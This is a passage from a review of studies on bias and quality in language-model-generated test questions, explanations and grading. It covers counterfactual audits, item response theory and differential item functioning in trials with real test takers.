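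Schaeffer and Taylor (2025), in *Finding a Place for AI in Inclusive Language Assessments*, compared generated questions with human-written ones. Both work for the ITSC Group, the organisation behind the G-TELP, an English proficiency test. They recruited 25 professional English teachers in the United States. All had graduate degrees in language teaching or applied linguistics, and three-quarters had at least 15 years' experience. They randomly assigned each teacher one of five surveys containing sets of listening questions, some generated and some written by humans, and the teachers looked for cultural, linguistic, gender and socio-economic bias.

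Reviewers perceived bias in both the generated and the human-written sets, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real difference, ranged from 0.17 for language to 0.76 for gender. With only 25 reviewers, or about five to a survey, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It therefore gives no reason to think generated questions are more biased than human ones, but it doesn't show that they are equally fair. Schaeffer and Taylor's presentation doesn't include the number of questions the reviewers flagged, so the results can't be compared directly with the ETS count.

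Schaeffer and Taylor also checked which kinds of bias reviewers reported together. In the generated sets, reports of cultural, linguistic and socio-economic bias tended to coincide, while in the human-written sets only cultural and linguistic bias did. They worry that overlapping biases could add up to a larger disadvantage for some test takers. But the study tested twelve such pairings, so one or two may seem significant by luck. Under a standard correction for this, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004, only the link in the human-written sets remains significant, though the strongest one in the generated sets (p = 0.0044) just misses. The pattern could also come from reviewers who object to many things at once.

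One generated conversation mentioned a convertible couch for guests, which a reviewer thought would resonate mostly with "white, middle-class American millennials". Another reviewer saw socio-economic bias in a discussion of chess. In the human-written sets, reviewers objected to the terms "attic", "security deposit" and "field day", an American school sports day. Schaeffer and Taylor conclude that the generated sets leaned towards Western middle-class lifestyles and the human-written ones towards the language of workplaces and institutions.

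Some of these objections are stronger than others. A test taker who has never heard of a field day may well misunderstand the question. Chess is played all over the world, often by people with little money, and a listening question that mentions it may not require any knowledge of the game. To find out which objections matter, researchers would have to compare how different groups answer the questions.

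Reviewers raised almost opposite complaints about gender, and an item writer would struggle to satisfy both. One reviewer criticised a generated conversation because the man seemed to know more than the woman, which reinforced a traditional stereotype. Another criticised human-written conversations because the roles of husband and wife seemed reversed, with a woman inheriting property that was not "typical" for a woman.

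Experts can agree much more closely when they have something to check against. The two retina specialists had reference answers and a scoring manual, and they practised on eight questions first. Their agreement scores were between 0.79 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Fairness is harder to check, because no textbook can settle whether chess is a sign of social class. Stowe and colleagues had detailed fairness guidelines, which probably helped, but they don't report how often their experts agreed. The Hong Kong reviewers resolved their differences by discussion, so the published counts don't show how much they disagreed at first.

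To get a more reliable count, researchers would mix generated and human-written questions from the same stage of drafting, hide their origin, and have several experts judge each one separately before discussing it. The Hong Kong study included human-written questions but did not hide their origin. The retinopathy study hid which model had written each question but included none written by people.

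## Experiments that change only the student's identity or writing style

A teacher who reads a model's comment on one essay cannot tell whether another student would have got the same comment for the same work. To find out, researchers run a counterfactual audit. They give a model the same work many times, change only what the text says or reveals about the student, and compare the model's responses.

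### How a counterfactual audit works

Social scientists first used the method on people. They sent employers matching résumés under names typical of White or Black applicants and counted the replies. Language models suit the method even better, because a researcher can send the same model thousands of prompts, each in a new conversation.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model marks boys and girls differently. She takes one essay and writes two prompts that differ only in whether they call the writer a boy or a girl. She runs each prompt many times, because the model's output is partly random and the same essay may get different marks. Then she repeats the test with other essays, in case the first was unusual, and compares the average marks.

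A difference between averages means little until one knows how much individual results vary. Many audits therefore report an effect size, d:

d = (m₁ − m₂) / s

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two groups' averages, and s is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a single result and its group's average. If explanations for one group average half a grade harder, and single explanations are typically two grades away from their group's average, d is 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If one result is drawn at random from each group, the first group's result is higher half the time when there is no difference and about 61% of the time when d is 0.38.

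Audits usually compare many groups, models and tasks, so some differences will look significant by chance. A strict correction guards against even one false alarm. A milder correction, which controls the false discovery rate, is meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the results it flags.

### Explanations that change with the student's profile

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether models explain the same problem differently to different students. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-20B (an open model), and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-32B. All four are older than today's leading models.

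The team invented 100 Indian and 100 American students. Each Indian profile gave a caste category, type of college, location, language of schooling, school board, gender, income and whether the student was disabled. The American profiles gave race instead of caste and the type of school instead of the board and language. Every model explained the same problems to every student: 21 from a standard mathematics collection and 50 in mathematics, physics and chemistry from India's engineering entrance exam. In a second task, the model chose the best of five ready-made explanations, which ranged from easy to hard.

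To measure how hard the written explanations were, Gupta and colleagues averaged three formulas that estimate the US school grade a reader needs. One of them, Flesch–Kincaid, is

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

Text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores at about grade 10. The other two formulas also use word and sentence length. None of the three measures how advanced the mathematics is.

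Income had the most consistent effect. All four models gave high-income students harder text than low-income students, in both countries. After correction for the number of tests, 34 income comparisons were significant, more than for any other attribute. But many of the gaps were small. On the entrance exam problems, GPT-4o-mini wrote at grade 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones (d = 0.21). For American students, the gap was 0.61 of a grade (d = 0.30). The largest income effect, d = 0.81, came from the choosing task, in which Qwen had to pick an explanation as if it were the student.

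The prestige of a student's college also affected how hard the text was. GPT-4o-mini wrote harder text for students at the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's elite engineering colleges, than for those at state colleges (d = 0.17). It also wrote harder text for Ivy League students than for community college students (d = 0.24). Qwen's gap between the same two groups was larger (d = 0.46).

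GPT-4o-mini explained the exam problems at a grade level of 10.57 for disabled American students and 11.33 for others (d = 0.38). Gupta and colleagues call this the largest single effect in the study, although they report larger ones for income and college. The profiles listed only "Disabled", without indicating whether the student needed simpler physics or something else, such as larger print. With Indian profiles, GPT-OSS-20B instead wrote slightly harder text for disabled students (d = 0.15 on the mathematics problems).

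Caste, race and gender mostly made no significant difference. Students at historically Black colleges got simpler text than Ivy League students (d = 0.28). The gap for community college students was almost as large, so prestige alone may explain the difference, though the historically Black colleges could also have served as a signal of race.

The paper's title refers to gaps that grow when disadvantages combine. The gap between the most and least privileged profiles reached 2.55 grades. This figure is less certain than those for single attributes, because the 100 Indian profiles cover only a fraction of the 5,184 possible combinations and few profiles share any given combination. The profiles also differ in several ways at once, so the main experiment is not strictly a one-change audit. In a separate run, the team varied one attribute at a time and found gaps in the same directions for income,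 college, disability, location and language of schooling.

The prompts included an instruction to suit the explanation to "this student's background and learning level", and the profile was the model's only information about the student. The results therefore show how models personalise when asked to, as they are in many educational products, but do not show that a model would simplify its answer unasked. A harder test would add the student's recent marks to the prompt and check whether income still affected the explanation.

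The wording of a prompt may also affect the size of the bias. Delikoura and colleagues cite research in which first-person prompts often drew more biased output than third-person ones. Gupta and colleagues had the models choose explanations both as a teacher and as the student. They write that the disability gap nearly doubled in the student role, which is inconsistent with their appendix, where they describe the effect of the role as minimal.

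### Is simpler text a harm or a help?

Gupta and colleagues describe the simpler explanations as a disadvantage, yet they make no claim about which level is best for learning.

Simpler text may well help students. The team acknowledges that a student who went to school in Hindi may follow physics more easily in short English sentences. Three of the four models wrote simpler text for students schooled in Hindi or a regional language (d = 0.14 to 0.26). A lower grade level can also just mean clearer writing, and needless complexity isn't useful in an explanation or a mathematics test.

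Simpler explanations may harm students by teaching them less. The paper prints two of Qwen's answers to a problem about a lamp and a capacitor connected in series to an alternating supply. The student has to find the phase angle, which measures how far the current and the voltage are out of step. The answer for a high-income IIT student scored at grade 18.7, assumed knowledge of calculus and complex numbers, and solved the problem. The answer for a disabled, low-income student at a state college scored at grade 8.4, began by explaining what a lamp and a capacitor do, and hit the length limit while still on the early steps. Without the limit, Qwen might have finished, but the student would still have had to read the basics first.

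Both answers mistakenly find the voltage across the capacitor by subtracting 100 from 200. In an alternating circuit the two voltages peak at different moments, so the correct value is √(200² − 100²), or about 173 volts. The harder explanation still reaches the right angle, 60°, because its last steps do not use the wrong figure. The readability formulas do not detect this error, and a student who receives the harder text is not necessarily getting better physics.

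*Low expectations don't always sound like low expectations* (Pedro, 2026) describes a paper by the psychologist Eddie Brummelman and colleagues, which argues that a teacher's praise, help and consolation can unintentionally suggest to pupils that the teacher expects little of them. Their paper draws together earlier research and does not test the idea in a new experiment. It also concerns teachers rather than language models, and a student who sees only one version of a model's explanation may not realise that it has been simplified.

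Simplifying an explanation by shortening its sentences while keeping all the physics would probably help many students, including those at an IIT, but leaving out steps would hurt students who could have followed them. Gupta and colleagues suggest offering explanations at several levels and letting the student choose, so that the software doesn't have to choose a level based on the student's background.

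### Marks that change with writing style

A model can respond to a student's background even if the prompt does not mention it, because the student's writing may reveal it. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and essay writing. They rewrote every answer three times, once with grammar mistakes, once in casual language and once in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. For one algebra question, the casual version ended with "boom x = 4", and the non-native version included "2x is becoming 8".

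Two open models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, marked all the answers on a scale of 1 to 10. The prompt included instructions to ignore grammar, spelling and style and not to penalise informal or non-standard English. The models still marked the rewritten essays down. The table shows the average drop in marks for each change.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
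|---|---|---|
| Casual language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six differences for essays were significant. The only significant difference among the twelve for mathematics and programming was that Qwen took an average of 0.40 points off mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. Jadhav and colleagues report no correction for the 18 comparisons. With the strict correction, that mathematics result and Qwen's penalty for grammar mistakes in essays would no longer be significant, but both would remain significant with the milder one.

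These effect sizes are not comparable with those for explanations, because this team divided the average loss by how much the loss varied from essay to essay. The d of 4.25 for Llama's penalty on casual essays is so large because nearly every casual essay lost about two points.

Jadhav and colleagues conclude that bias is worse where marking is more subjective. That may well be right, but the experiment could exaggerate the difference. All the original answers were good, and both models gave most of the mathematics answers almost full marks, whatever their style. Style might matter more when an answer is wrong and the mark depends on how much credit the model gives for the working.

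It is also harder to change the style of an essay without changing its content. A casual rewrite leaves an equation intact but may remove a qualification from an argument or a link between two points. The human markers gave one score per question, not one per version, so their scores cannot show whether the casual essays were worse. Adding grammar mistakes probably damages an argument least, and it lowered scores the least. Some of the two-point loss for casual language may therefore be due to weaker essays.

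A penalty for slang can be fair in a course on academic English, where formal writing is part of what is being assessed. Here the prompt excluded style from the grading criteria, so any penalty for style went against the instructions. It is unclear how much the instructions helped, because every prompt contained them.

### Marks and plans that change with stated race

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) mainly analyses earlier research on the automatic marking of short answers, but it also includes two experiments on race. In the first, on 1 May 2024, Hardy gave ChatGPT the same third-grader's story about astronauts twice and asked for a mark from 0 to 2 for spelling, grammar and punctuation. The story got 1 when the prompt described the writer as White and 0 when it described the writer as Black.

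ChatGPT's comments also differed, citing "several" spelling and grammar errors in one case and "numerous" errors in the other, although the text was identical. Both comments wrongly listed "youre" as a capitalisation mistake.

A single run of each prompt is weak evidence of bias. If ChatGPT were equally likely to give this story 0 or 1, whatever the student's race, the White student would still get the higher mark in a quarter of such experiments. Hardy offers the result as an example of how easily biased output can appear, and notes that a teacher may generate only one response.

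The second experiment is stronger. In July 2024 Hardy used Khanmigo, an AI assistant from the education non-profit Khan Academy, to draft Individualized Education Programs, the legally binding plans that American schools write for children in special education. Every prompt described a child who was struggling in a third-grade mathematics class but good at sports, and the only detail that changed was the child's race. Hardy also varied the number of spaces in the prompts to get different plans without changing the meaning. The prompts produced 69 distinct, usable plans: 25 for Black children, 23 for Hispanic children and 21 for White children.

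| Measure in the plan | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-group or one-to-one teaching by the teacher | 28% | 43% | 81% |
| Timers to keep the child on task | 48% | 4% | 10% |
| Consistent routines to reduce misbehaviour | 60% | 30% | 5% |

White children were far more likely to get extra teaching, and Black children were more likely to get measures to control their behaviour. Hardy tested 16 measures for differences between the groups, and the three in the table would remain statistically significant even after a strict correction for the number of tests. However, the usual tests assume independent results, and plans from prompts that differ only in their spacing may not be independent.

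Hardy also gave Khanmigo poor input on purpose, entering the child's race in the field for the type of disability and providing no information about a disability. A teacher who filled in the form properly might get smaller differences, but would be unlikely to notice them, because each plan has the same format and confident tone, and the pattern appears only when someone compares dozens of plans.

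Less obvious details may have similar effects. Hardy cites 2024 work by the education researcher Melissa Warr as evidence that a student's stated preferences can trigger biased output. An audit that changed only the student's race would miss this.

### An audit in which GPT-3.5 favoured Black students

Models do not always favour White students. *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models* (2025), from the US National Board of Medical Examiners, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose which of two students should win a mathematics award. Each prompt showed both students' answers to 20 fourth-grade questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress. The students always had the same total score but usually got different questions right, which gave the model some basis for choosing.

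Only the first names signalled race. In mortgage records, five of the names, such as Susan and Linda, belonged mostly to White women, and five, such as Latoya and Lakisha, belonged mostly to Black women. Each pair of answer sheets appeared in four prompts, so that each student was paired with each sheet twice, once listed first and once listed second. This kept the order of the names and the choice of questions from biasing the result. The experiment used 2,000 prompts in all.

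GPT-3.5 made a clear choice in 1,596 cases and picked the student with the Black name in 1,061 of them, or 66.5%. This is also bias, because the scores were equal. When asked to explain its choice, GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote that one student had scored higher, even while giving both scores as 10.

GPT-4 chose the Black-named student 291 times and the White-named student 276 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those 567 choices rule out a preference as strong as GPT-3.5's, but not a slight one in either direction. In the remaining cases, almost three-quarters of the total, GPT-4 did not choose between the students, which was reasonable given the tied scores.

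The way a prompt signals race can affect the outcome. In early trials that stated race openly, GPT-3.5 was less likely to choose a winner and more likely to comment that race was irrelevant. A test that states race openly could therefore miss a bias that appears when names signal it. But names suggest other things besides race. Linda and Susan, for instance, may sound older than Latoya. The audit also used only women's names, because the men's names in the records were less distinctive.

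GPT-3.5 favoured Black students for an award, while Khanmigo gave them less teaching. The two experiments differ in the model, the task and the way they signalled race, so their results do not contradict each other. But a school cannot assume that a result for one model or task will hold for another.

### How human teachers compare

Human teachers also respond to who a student appears to be. *What happens when teachers are asked to communicate high expectations?* (Pedro, 2026) describes an experiment by Yasemin Copur-Gencturk, Ian Thacker and Joseph Cimpian in which 963 American teachers wrote feedback on the same mathematics work, but the race and gender of the student in the photograph beside it varied. This part of the design resembles a counterfactual audit. The experiment also tested an instruction. One group of teachers gave feedback as usual, while the other also had to stress their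 high standards and make clear that the student could meet them.

The instruction partly worked. The share of feedback that mentioned both strengths and weaknesses rose from 26.4% to 38.6%. Positive comments about the student's mathematical ability rose from 2.1% to 8.1%. But negative comments also rose, from 0.5% to 2.7% for mathematical ability and from 0.5% to 2.8% for effort.

These effects varied with the photograph. The instruction led to more negative comments about ability for both Black and White girls. Negative comments about effort rose significantly for every group except White boys. The increase for White boys may have only just missed the significance threshold, so this exception is limited evidence of a difference between groups. *New study finds that asking teachers to set high expectations* (Evaristo, 2026), the University of Southern California's own announcement, describes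 the differences by race and gender as small.

Teachers also adjust the difficulty of work to a label. *High expectations are also about the tasks we give students* (Pedro, 2026) reports a study by Marilyn DePietto and Bruce Torff in which 157 mathematics teachers saw the same eight tasks, described as for either high-achieving or low-achieving students. The results suggest that the label affected how much challenge teachers would offer. Models similarly wrote simpler explanations for poorer students, but past achievement is a much better guide than family income to what a student can follow.

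None of this shows whether models or teachers are more biased. The studies of teachers used counts of comment types or questions about tasks, while the audits of models measured reading levels, marks and choices. A fair comparison would give teachers and models the same work, information about the student and instructions, then have people rate the feedback without knowing who wrote it.

Even equal amounts of bias in teachers and models could have different consequences. Teachers differ from one another, and most students have many of them over the years, whereas thousands of schools may use the same model. But a school or developer can test a model with thousands of invented students before using it, which nobody can do with a teacher.

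### Real prompts and real students

An audit shows how a model responds to information about a student, but not how often real prompts contain it. A teacher who wants an explanation of phase angles has little reason to mention the student's family income. But an essay may have a name at the top, a special education form may ask about disability, and a tutoring product may keep a profile of each student. Writing style is hardest to keep out because it is part of the work, so the essay-marking experiment is closer to ordinary use than those with invented profiles. Researchers would need records of what teachers and students type to learn how common the other signals are.

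The audits also involved no real students, so they cannot show whether anyone learned less or lost confidence. A student may not notice that an explanation is half a grade simpler, and a teacher may correct an unfair mark before the student sees it.

Still, the wording of feedback can change what students do. Yeager et al. (2014), in *Breaking the cycle of mistrust*, ran experiments in which seventh-graders received critical comments from their teacher. Some students' feedback also emphasised the teacher's high standards and belief that the student could meet them. In the first experiment, this added message made students more likely to submit a revised essay, and in the second it improved their final drafts. The effects were generally stronger for African American students than for White students.

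That message was a deliberate attempt to build trust, and a change from "several" errors to "numerous" errors is much slighter. Researchers could test whether such differences matter by taking pairs of explanations or comments from an audit, giving each student one of the two at random, and comparing how much the students learn or how well they revise.

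## Trials in which people answer generated questions

A reviewer can object to a question that mentions chess or a field day, but only test takers' answers can show whether the mention lowers anyone's score. Testing organisations therefore try out new questions on people before the questions count towards a score. Researchers can compare generated questions with human-written ones in the same way, but few have. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 60 papers on generating questions with language models, most of which did not analyse how the questions performed.

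### The item response model

Test makers describe an item with a formula for the chance that a particular person answers it correctly. In the two-parameter logistic model, which Allan Birnbaum published in 1968, the formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β))).

- θ (theta) is the person's ability, on a scale where the average is 0 and most people fall between −2 and 2.
- β (beta) is the item's difficulty, meaning the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of answering correctly.
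- α (alpha) is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance rises with ability.

For an item with β = 0 and α = 1, a person with an ability of −1 has a 27% chance of answering correctly and a person with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance. If α is 2 instead, the chances are 12% and 88%, so the item separates the two people better. If α is close to 0, they have almost the same chance, so their answers provide little information about their abilities.

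A negative α means that stronger test-takers do worse on a question, which can happen when the answer key is wrong. A trial can therefore reveal a wrong key that every reviewer missed. It is much less likely to reveal a false sentence in a reading passage if nobody needs that sentence to answer the question.

### Differential item functioning

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly despite having the same ability (θ). Suppose that an item has α = 1 and β = 0 for one group, but an unfamiliar reference raises β to 0.4 for another. A person of average ability (θ = 0) has a 50% chance of answering correctly in the first group and a chance of 1/(1 + exp(0.4)), or about 40%, in the second. Four such items would lower the expected score of a person of average ability in the second group by about 0.4 points. This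 difference is small on a long test but can matter to someone close to the pass mark.

An item's α can also differ between groups. The item then separates strong from weak test takers better in one group than in the other, and the size of the gap between the groups depends on ability.

Nobody can observe θ directly, so researchers estimate it, usually from the same test. The simplest method, which appears in the Center for Applied Linguistics' *Ensuring Fairness in Language Proficiency Assessments* (2018), is to sort test takers into bands of equal estimated ability and compare the groups within each band, one item at a time. Another is to fit an equation to the answers:

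ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁θ + b₂G + b₃θG.

Here P is the chance of a correct answer, and G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The left-hand side is the log-odds. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, the item has no DIF. A non-zero b₂ means a constant gap between the groups on the log-odds scale, and a non-zero b₃ means a gap that changes with ability. In the example above, b₂ is −0.4.

Comparing people of equal ability separates differential item functioning (DIF) from a true difference in the groups' average ability. Duolingo (2025) calls this true difference "impact" in a report on its English test.

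An item can show DIF and still be fair. A science item about magnets may show DIF because one group has learned more about magnets, which the test is supposed to measure. Someone still has to read each flagged item and decide whether the gap comes from the knowledge or skill being tested.

### Human-written and generated items at Duolingo

In 2023, Duolingo's researchers compared human-written and generated items using answers from the Duolingo English Test, an online exam that many universities accept from applicants. People had already reviewed all the items for fairness. The two kinds of item showed similar amounts of differential item functioning (DIF) overall, but the amounts differed for certain groups of test takers. The researchers compared Mac and Windows users, among other groups, because Mac users tend to be better off.

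Human-written and generated tests can contain similar numbers of biased items but disadvantage different groups. Suppose ten human-written items hinder older test takers and two hinder Windows users, while two generated items hinder older test takers and ten hinder Windows users. The total is twelve in both cases, but switching to generated items would help older test takers and hurt Windows users.

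The researchers concluded that human reviewers cannot spot every bias in advance, whether people or models write the items. They recommended choosing reviewers who are as diverse as the test takers. The DIF that remained after review supports the conclusion, although some of it may come from real differences in knowledge of English. The recommendation is plausible, but the comparison did not test whether a more diverse panel would catch more bias. Its results also do not apply to items that nobody has reviewed, and its generated items came from models that are now several years old.

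According to slides from Duolingo (2024), the company analyses items for bias once they are in use and then carries out a second fairness review. Duolingo's *DET technical manual* (2025) says that staff test each background characteristic both alone and with the others held constant. If the women who take the test are younger on average than the men, an item about school life that favours young people will seem to favour women unless age is held constant. On its blog, Duolingo describes comparing age groups within each gender and genders within each age group. It also checks whether screen size affects answers to items with images.

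Staff keep a flagged item if the gap reflects something the test should measure or is too small to affect scores unduly. They revise or retire items with large gaps they cannot justify. The company certified 467,174 tests in the year to June 2025, so it can detect much smaller gaps than a trial with a few hundred people. But the manual's section on DIF does not give the number of flagged items or separate generated items from human-written ones, so it does not update the 2023 comparison.

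### Polish teachers and pupils judge the same kind of items

The IEA project that found Polish items with no correct answer also tried out generated items on children. In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues had GPT-4o write fourth-grade mathematics and science items in the style of TIMSS, IEA's international test in those subjects. They corrected spelling and removed duplicates but edited little else.

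Five mathematics teachers and five science teachers each rated 80 generated items and 20 real TIMSS items in their subject. GPT-4o wrote the generated items after being given between zero and five TIMSS items as examples, and the ratings of its items varied somewhat with the number of examples. The mathematics teachers rated 94% of the TIMSS items and 85–95% of the generated ones as mathematically correct. They considered 66% of the TIMSS items and 46–63% of the generated ones ready to use. The science teachers considered 58% of the TIMSS items and 39–51% of the generated ones ready to use.

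Some generated items were faulty. In one, three kilograms of apples cost 12 złoty and two kilograms of pears cost 8 złoty, and pupils had to find the total price of one kilogram of each. The answer is 8 złoty, but the options were 4, 5, 6 and 10. In another, pupils had to add 123 and 456, and the correct answer, 579, appeared twice among the options.

A third item asked for the biggest number that pupils could add to 84 and still get a multiple of 4. There is no biggest number, because any multiple of 4 works. When the team asked the model to solve the problem, it answered 4, although its explanation listed 8, 12 and 16 as numbers that would also work. It also judged the problem suitable for fifth- or sixth-graders, so having the model check its own items would not have caught this error.

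The teachers' ratings of whether an item had exactly one correct answer did not differ significantly between generated and TIMSS items. In science, generated items did slightly better, at 83–91% against 80% for TIMSS. Specialists had edited and piloted the TIMSS items for an international test, so it is unlikely that a fifth of them had several correct answers or none, and the science teachers probably marked some sound items as faulty. They also agreed less with one another than the mathematics teachers did. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.71 on this question, against 0.90 in mathematics, and only 0.20 on whether an item was ready to use.

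For the trial with pupils, GPT-4o wrote a new set of items. The team took the first 64 that had a correct answer among the options, no repeated options and no false statements. They added 32 earlier items that the teachers had rated highly. Because of this screening, the trial cannot show how often GPT-4o writes a wrong answer key. In autumn 2024, 1,201 fourth-graders at 36 schools in southern Poland answered a mixture of these 96 items and 96 from TIMSS. Each child got a quarter of the items, so about 300 children saw each one.

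The table combines the two subjects. It covers 96 generated items and 95 from TIMSS, because a technical error spoiled one.

| Problem | Generated items | TIMSS items |
|---|---|---|
| Negative discrimination (α of 0 or less) | 4 | 0 |
| Low discrimination (α above 0 but below 0.5) | 11 | 6 |
| Too easy (β below −2) | 14 | 4 |
| Too hard (β above 2) | 18 | 1 |
| A distractor that fewer than 5% of pupils chose | 16 | 23 |
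| DIF between boys and girls | 2 | 2 |
| At least one problem, including poor fit to the model | 55 | 37 |

The generated and TIMSS items differed most clearly in difficulty, with 32 generated items outside the intended range compared with 5 from TIMSS. Discrimination was also weak in more of the generated items, 15 compared with 6, but chance could just about explain this gap. The generated items had fewer useless distractors, partly because the team did not check for them in items that more than 85% of pupils answered correctly, and many of the generated mathematics items were very easy.

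Despite these faults, the generated items and the TIMSS items measured almost the same thing. Pupils' ability on the two sets correlated at 0.88 in mathematics and 0.90 in science, where 1 would be a perfect match.

### Where the teachers and the statistics agreed

The teachers had found many of the generated mathematics items too easy and many of the generated science items too hard. The pupils' answers confirmed both patterns, with 9 of the 48 mathematics items proving too easy and 13 of the 48 science items too hard.

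Choosing items that teachers liked was less successful. In mathematics, 10 of the 16 items approved by experienced teachers had at least one problem, compared with 13 of the 32 that the team had taken without teachers' ratings. The teachers had also approved two of the three items with negative discrimination, on which stronger pupils did worse than weaker ones.

In science, the approved items did better. Half had a problem, compared with three-quarters of the others, and only one approved item was too hard. Muszyński and colleagues take this as a sign that teachers can judge difficulty well. But 14 of the 16 approved science items were multiple-choice, and the generated science items that were too hard mostly required pupils to write their own answers, so the format may account for much of the improvement.

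Asking the model for "challenging" items did not reliably make them harder. Some were very hard, but a group of them were very easy.

The team tested for DIF between boys and girls by fitting the equation given earlier to their answers, with a strict correction for the number of items. They found DIF in four science items, two generated and two from TIMSS. Three items about electrical conductivity favoured boys, and one about staying healthy favoured girls. Electricity is part of the science curriculum, so the gap on those three items may reflect a real difference in what boys and girls know about it.

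Repeating a fair item can still bias a test. GPT-4o often returned to the same topics, including electrical conductance, and about 10% of its items were near-duplicates. If nobody removed the repeats, a test might contain several questions about conductors, and any advantage boys have on that topic would count several times. The team did not test this, but their analysis shows that the repetition had measurable effects. Pupils' answers to some pairs of generated items about conductance, and to pairs about the area of a rectangle, were more alike than their overall ability could explain.

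### College exams from a model that judges its own questions

Isley and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, write ten-question exams for American college courses. The model wrote a question based on the syllabus and earlier homework or exams, then rated it good or bad. The program added examples of both kinds to the prompt and repeated the process until it had 20 good questions. In a final round, o3-mini checked the answers, discarded any question whose answer key it rejected, and kept the ten it rated hardest.

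The study covered 91 classes with 1,686 students. In 71 classes, 1,208 students took a generated exam. The other 478 students, in 20 statistics classes, answered questions from a 2012 practice paper for the Advanced Placement (AP) exam, which high-school students take to earn college credit. Neither students nor instructors knew where the questions came from. All the students had taken the same test of quantitative reasoning at the start of the semester, so the team could place everyone's ability on one scale.

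Students answered 60% of the generated questions correctly and 39% of the AP questions. The average difficulty was −0.45 for the generated questions and 0.35 for the AP questions. Average discrimination was about the same, at 1.3 for the generated questions and 1.2 for the AP questions. The 95% interval for this difference runs from −0.09 to 0.25, so average discrimination might be higher for the AP questions.

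Isley and colleagues did not assign the exams at random. Only statistics classes got AP questions, while the generated exams covered subjects from programming to biochemistry. They acknowledge that the results could therefore reflect differences between subjects or students as well as between questions. They also assume that each student's ability stayed constant over the semester, an assumption that would distort the comparison if one set of classes improved more than the other.

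The averages for the generated exams are better evidence about whole exams than about single questions. Only one course took each generated exam, and a class had about 17 participating students on average. With so few answers per question, the statistical model pulls each estimate towards the average for all questions. This may be why none of the generated questions had low discrimination, while 8% of the AP questions did. Each AP question had about 200 answers, enough for the model to detect low discrimination.

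The model also allows only positive discrimination values, so a question with a wrong key, on which strong students do worse, could not get the negative value that would reveal the error. Since o3-mini checked its own keys, a mistake it repeated when checking could have gone unnoticed.

Isley and colleagues analysed difficulty, discrimination and reliability, but not differential item functioning (DIF), for which a class of 17 students would have been far too small. Their results are encouraging for a teacher who needs a workable quiz, but they are not evidence that the questions were fair to different groups.

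They also cite two smaller trials that compared discrimination, which is how well a question separates stronger from weaker test takers. Generated questions did slightly worse in the trial with 36 students and slightly better in the one with 207 people.

### An entrance exam in Mexico and a course test in Warsaw

Ruiz-Mendoza and Pedroza-Zúñiga (2025), in *Rasch-based comparison of items created with and without generative AI*, tried out 28 items about written language in the entrance exam of the Autonomous University of Baja California. ChatGPT 4.0 wrote the items, and two human judges and ChatGPT reviewed them. The 2,263 people who sat the exam in November 2023 each took one of six versions. Each version had four or five generated items, so roughly 380 people answered each generated item. The generated items did not count towards scores.

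Ruiz-Mendoza and Pedroza-Zúñiga conclude that ChatGPT's items separate strong from weak applicants better than human-written ones. But they directly compared only nine items of each kind, and the difference in how well the items separated applicants was not statistically significant. The only significant difference was that the generated items were harder.

The researchers wanted a correlation of more than 0.20 between answering an item correctly and a person's total score, but 13 of the 28 generated items fell below 0.20, and six were at 0.05 or lower. Those six would contribute almost nothing to ranking applicants. The human-written items may have been no better, since the averages for the two sets of nine were almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.24. A pilot is meant to find such items, so they do harm only if they stay in the exam.

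Ruiz-Mendoza and Pedroza-Zúñiga cite the nearly equal average exam scores of women (997.8) and men (1,000.7) as evidence against bias. But the generated items were pilot items, which do not count towards the score, so this comparison leaves them out. Equal averages could also hide some items that favour women and others that favour men. The researchers did not test for DIF and leave differences in item difficulty by gender to later research.

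*Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues, 2025) describes a 22-question test that GPT-4o wrote for a natural language processing course at the Warsaw University of Technology. The 45 students who took the test also rated each question from one to five stars. Every student gave the same answer on five questions, which left 17 to analyse. The paper reports strong discrimination, averaging 0.75, but 10 of the 17 values in its table are negative, and the average of all 17 is about −0.13.

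Neither average is very informative, because the team estimated a single trait from both the students' answers and their star ratings. A high θ may partly reflect how much a student liked the questions.

Their test for DIF flagged two questions, but it compared students above and below the middle of the ability range rather than groups such as women and men. It therefore could not have shown that a question disadvantaged a social group. One of the gaps was 76.6 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.4 in the worked example. A value that large usually means that the calculation failed for lack of data.

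### Why finding no DIF does not prove fairness

Only Duolingo and the Polish team tested generated items for DIF between social groups, and the Polish trial was too small to reliably find modest gaps. Suppose 150 boys and 150 girls of average ability answer the item from the worked example, with a 50% chance of getting it right in one group and 40% in the other. The difference between their results would typically stray from the true gap by almost six percentage points, and a statistical test with the usual 5% threshold would detect the gap about 41% of the time.

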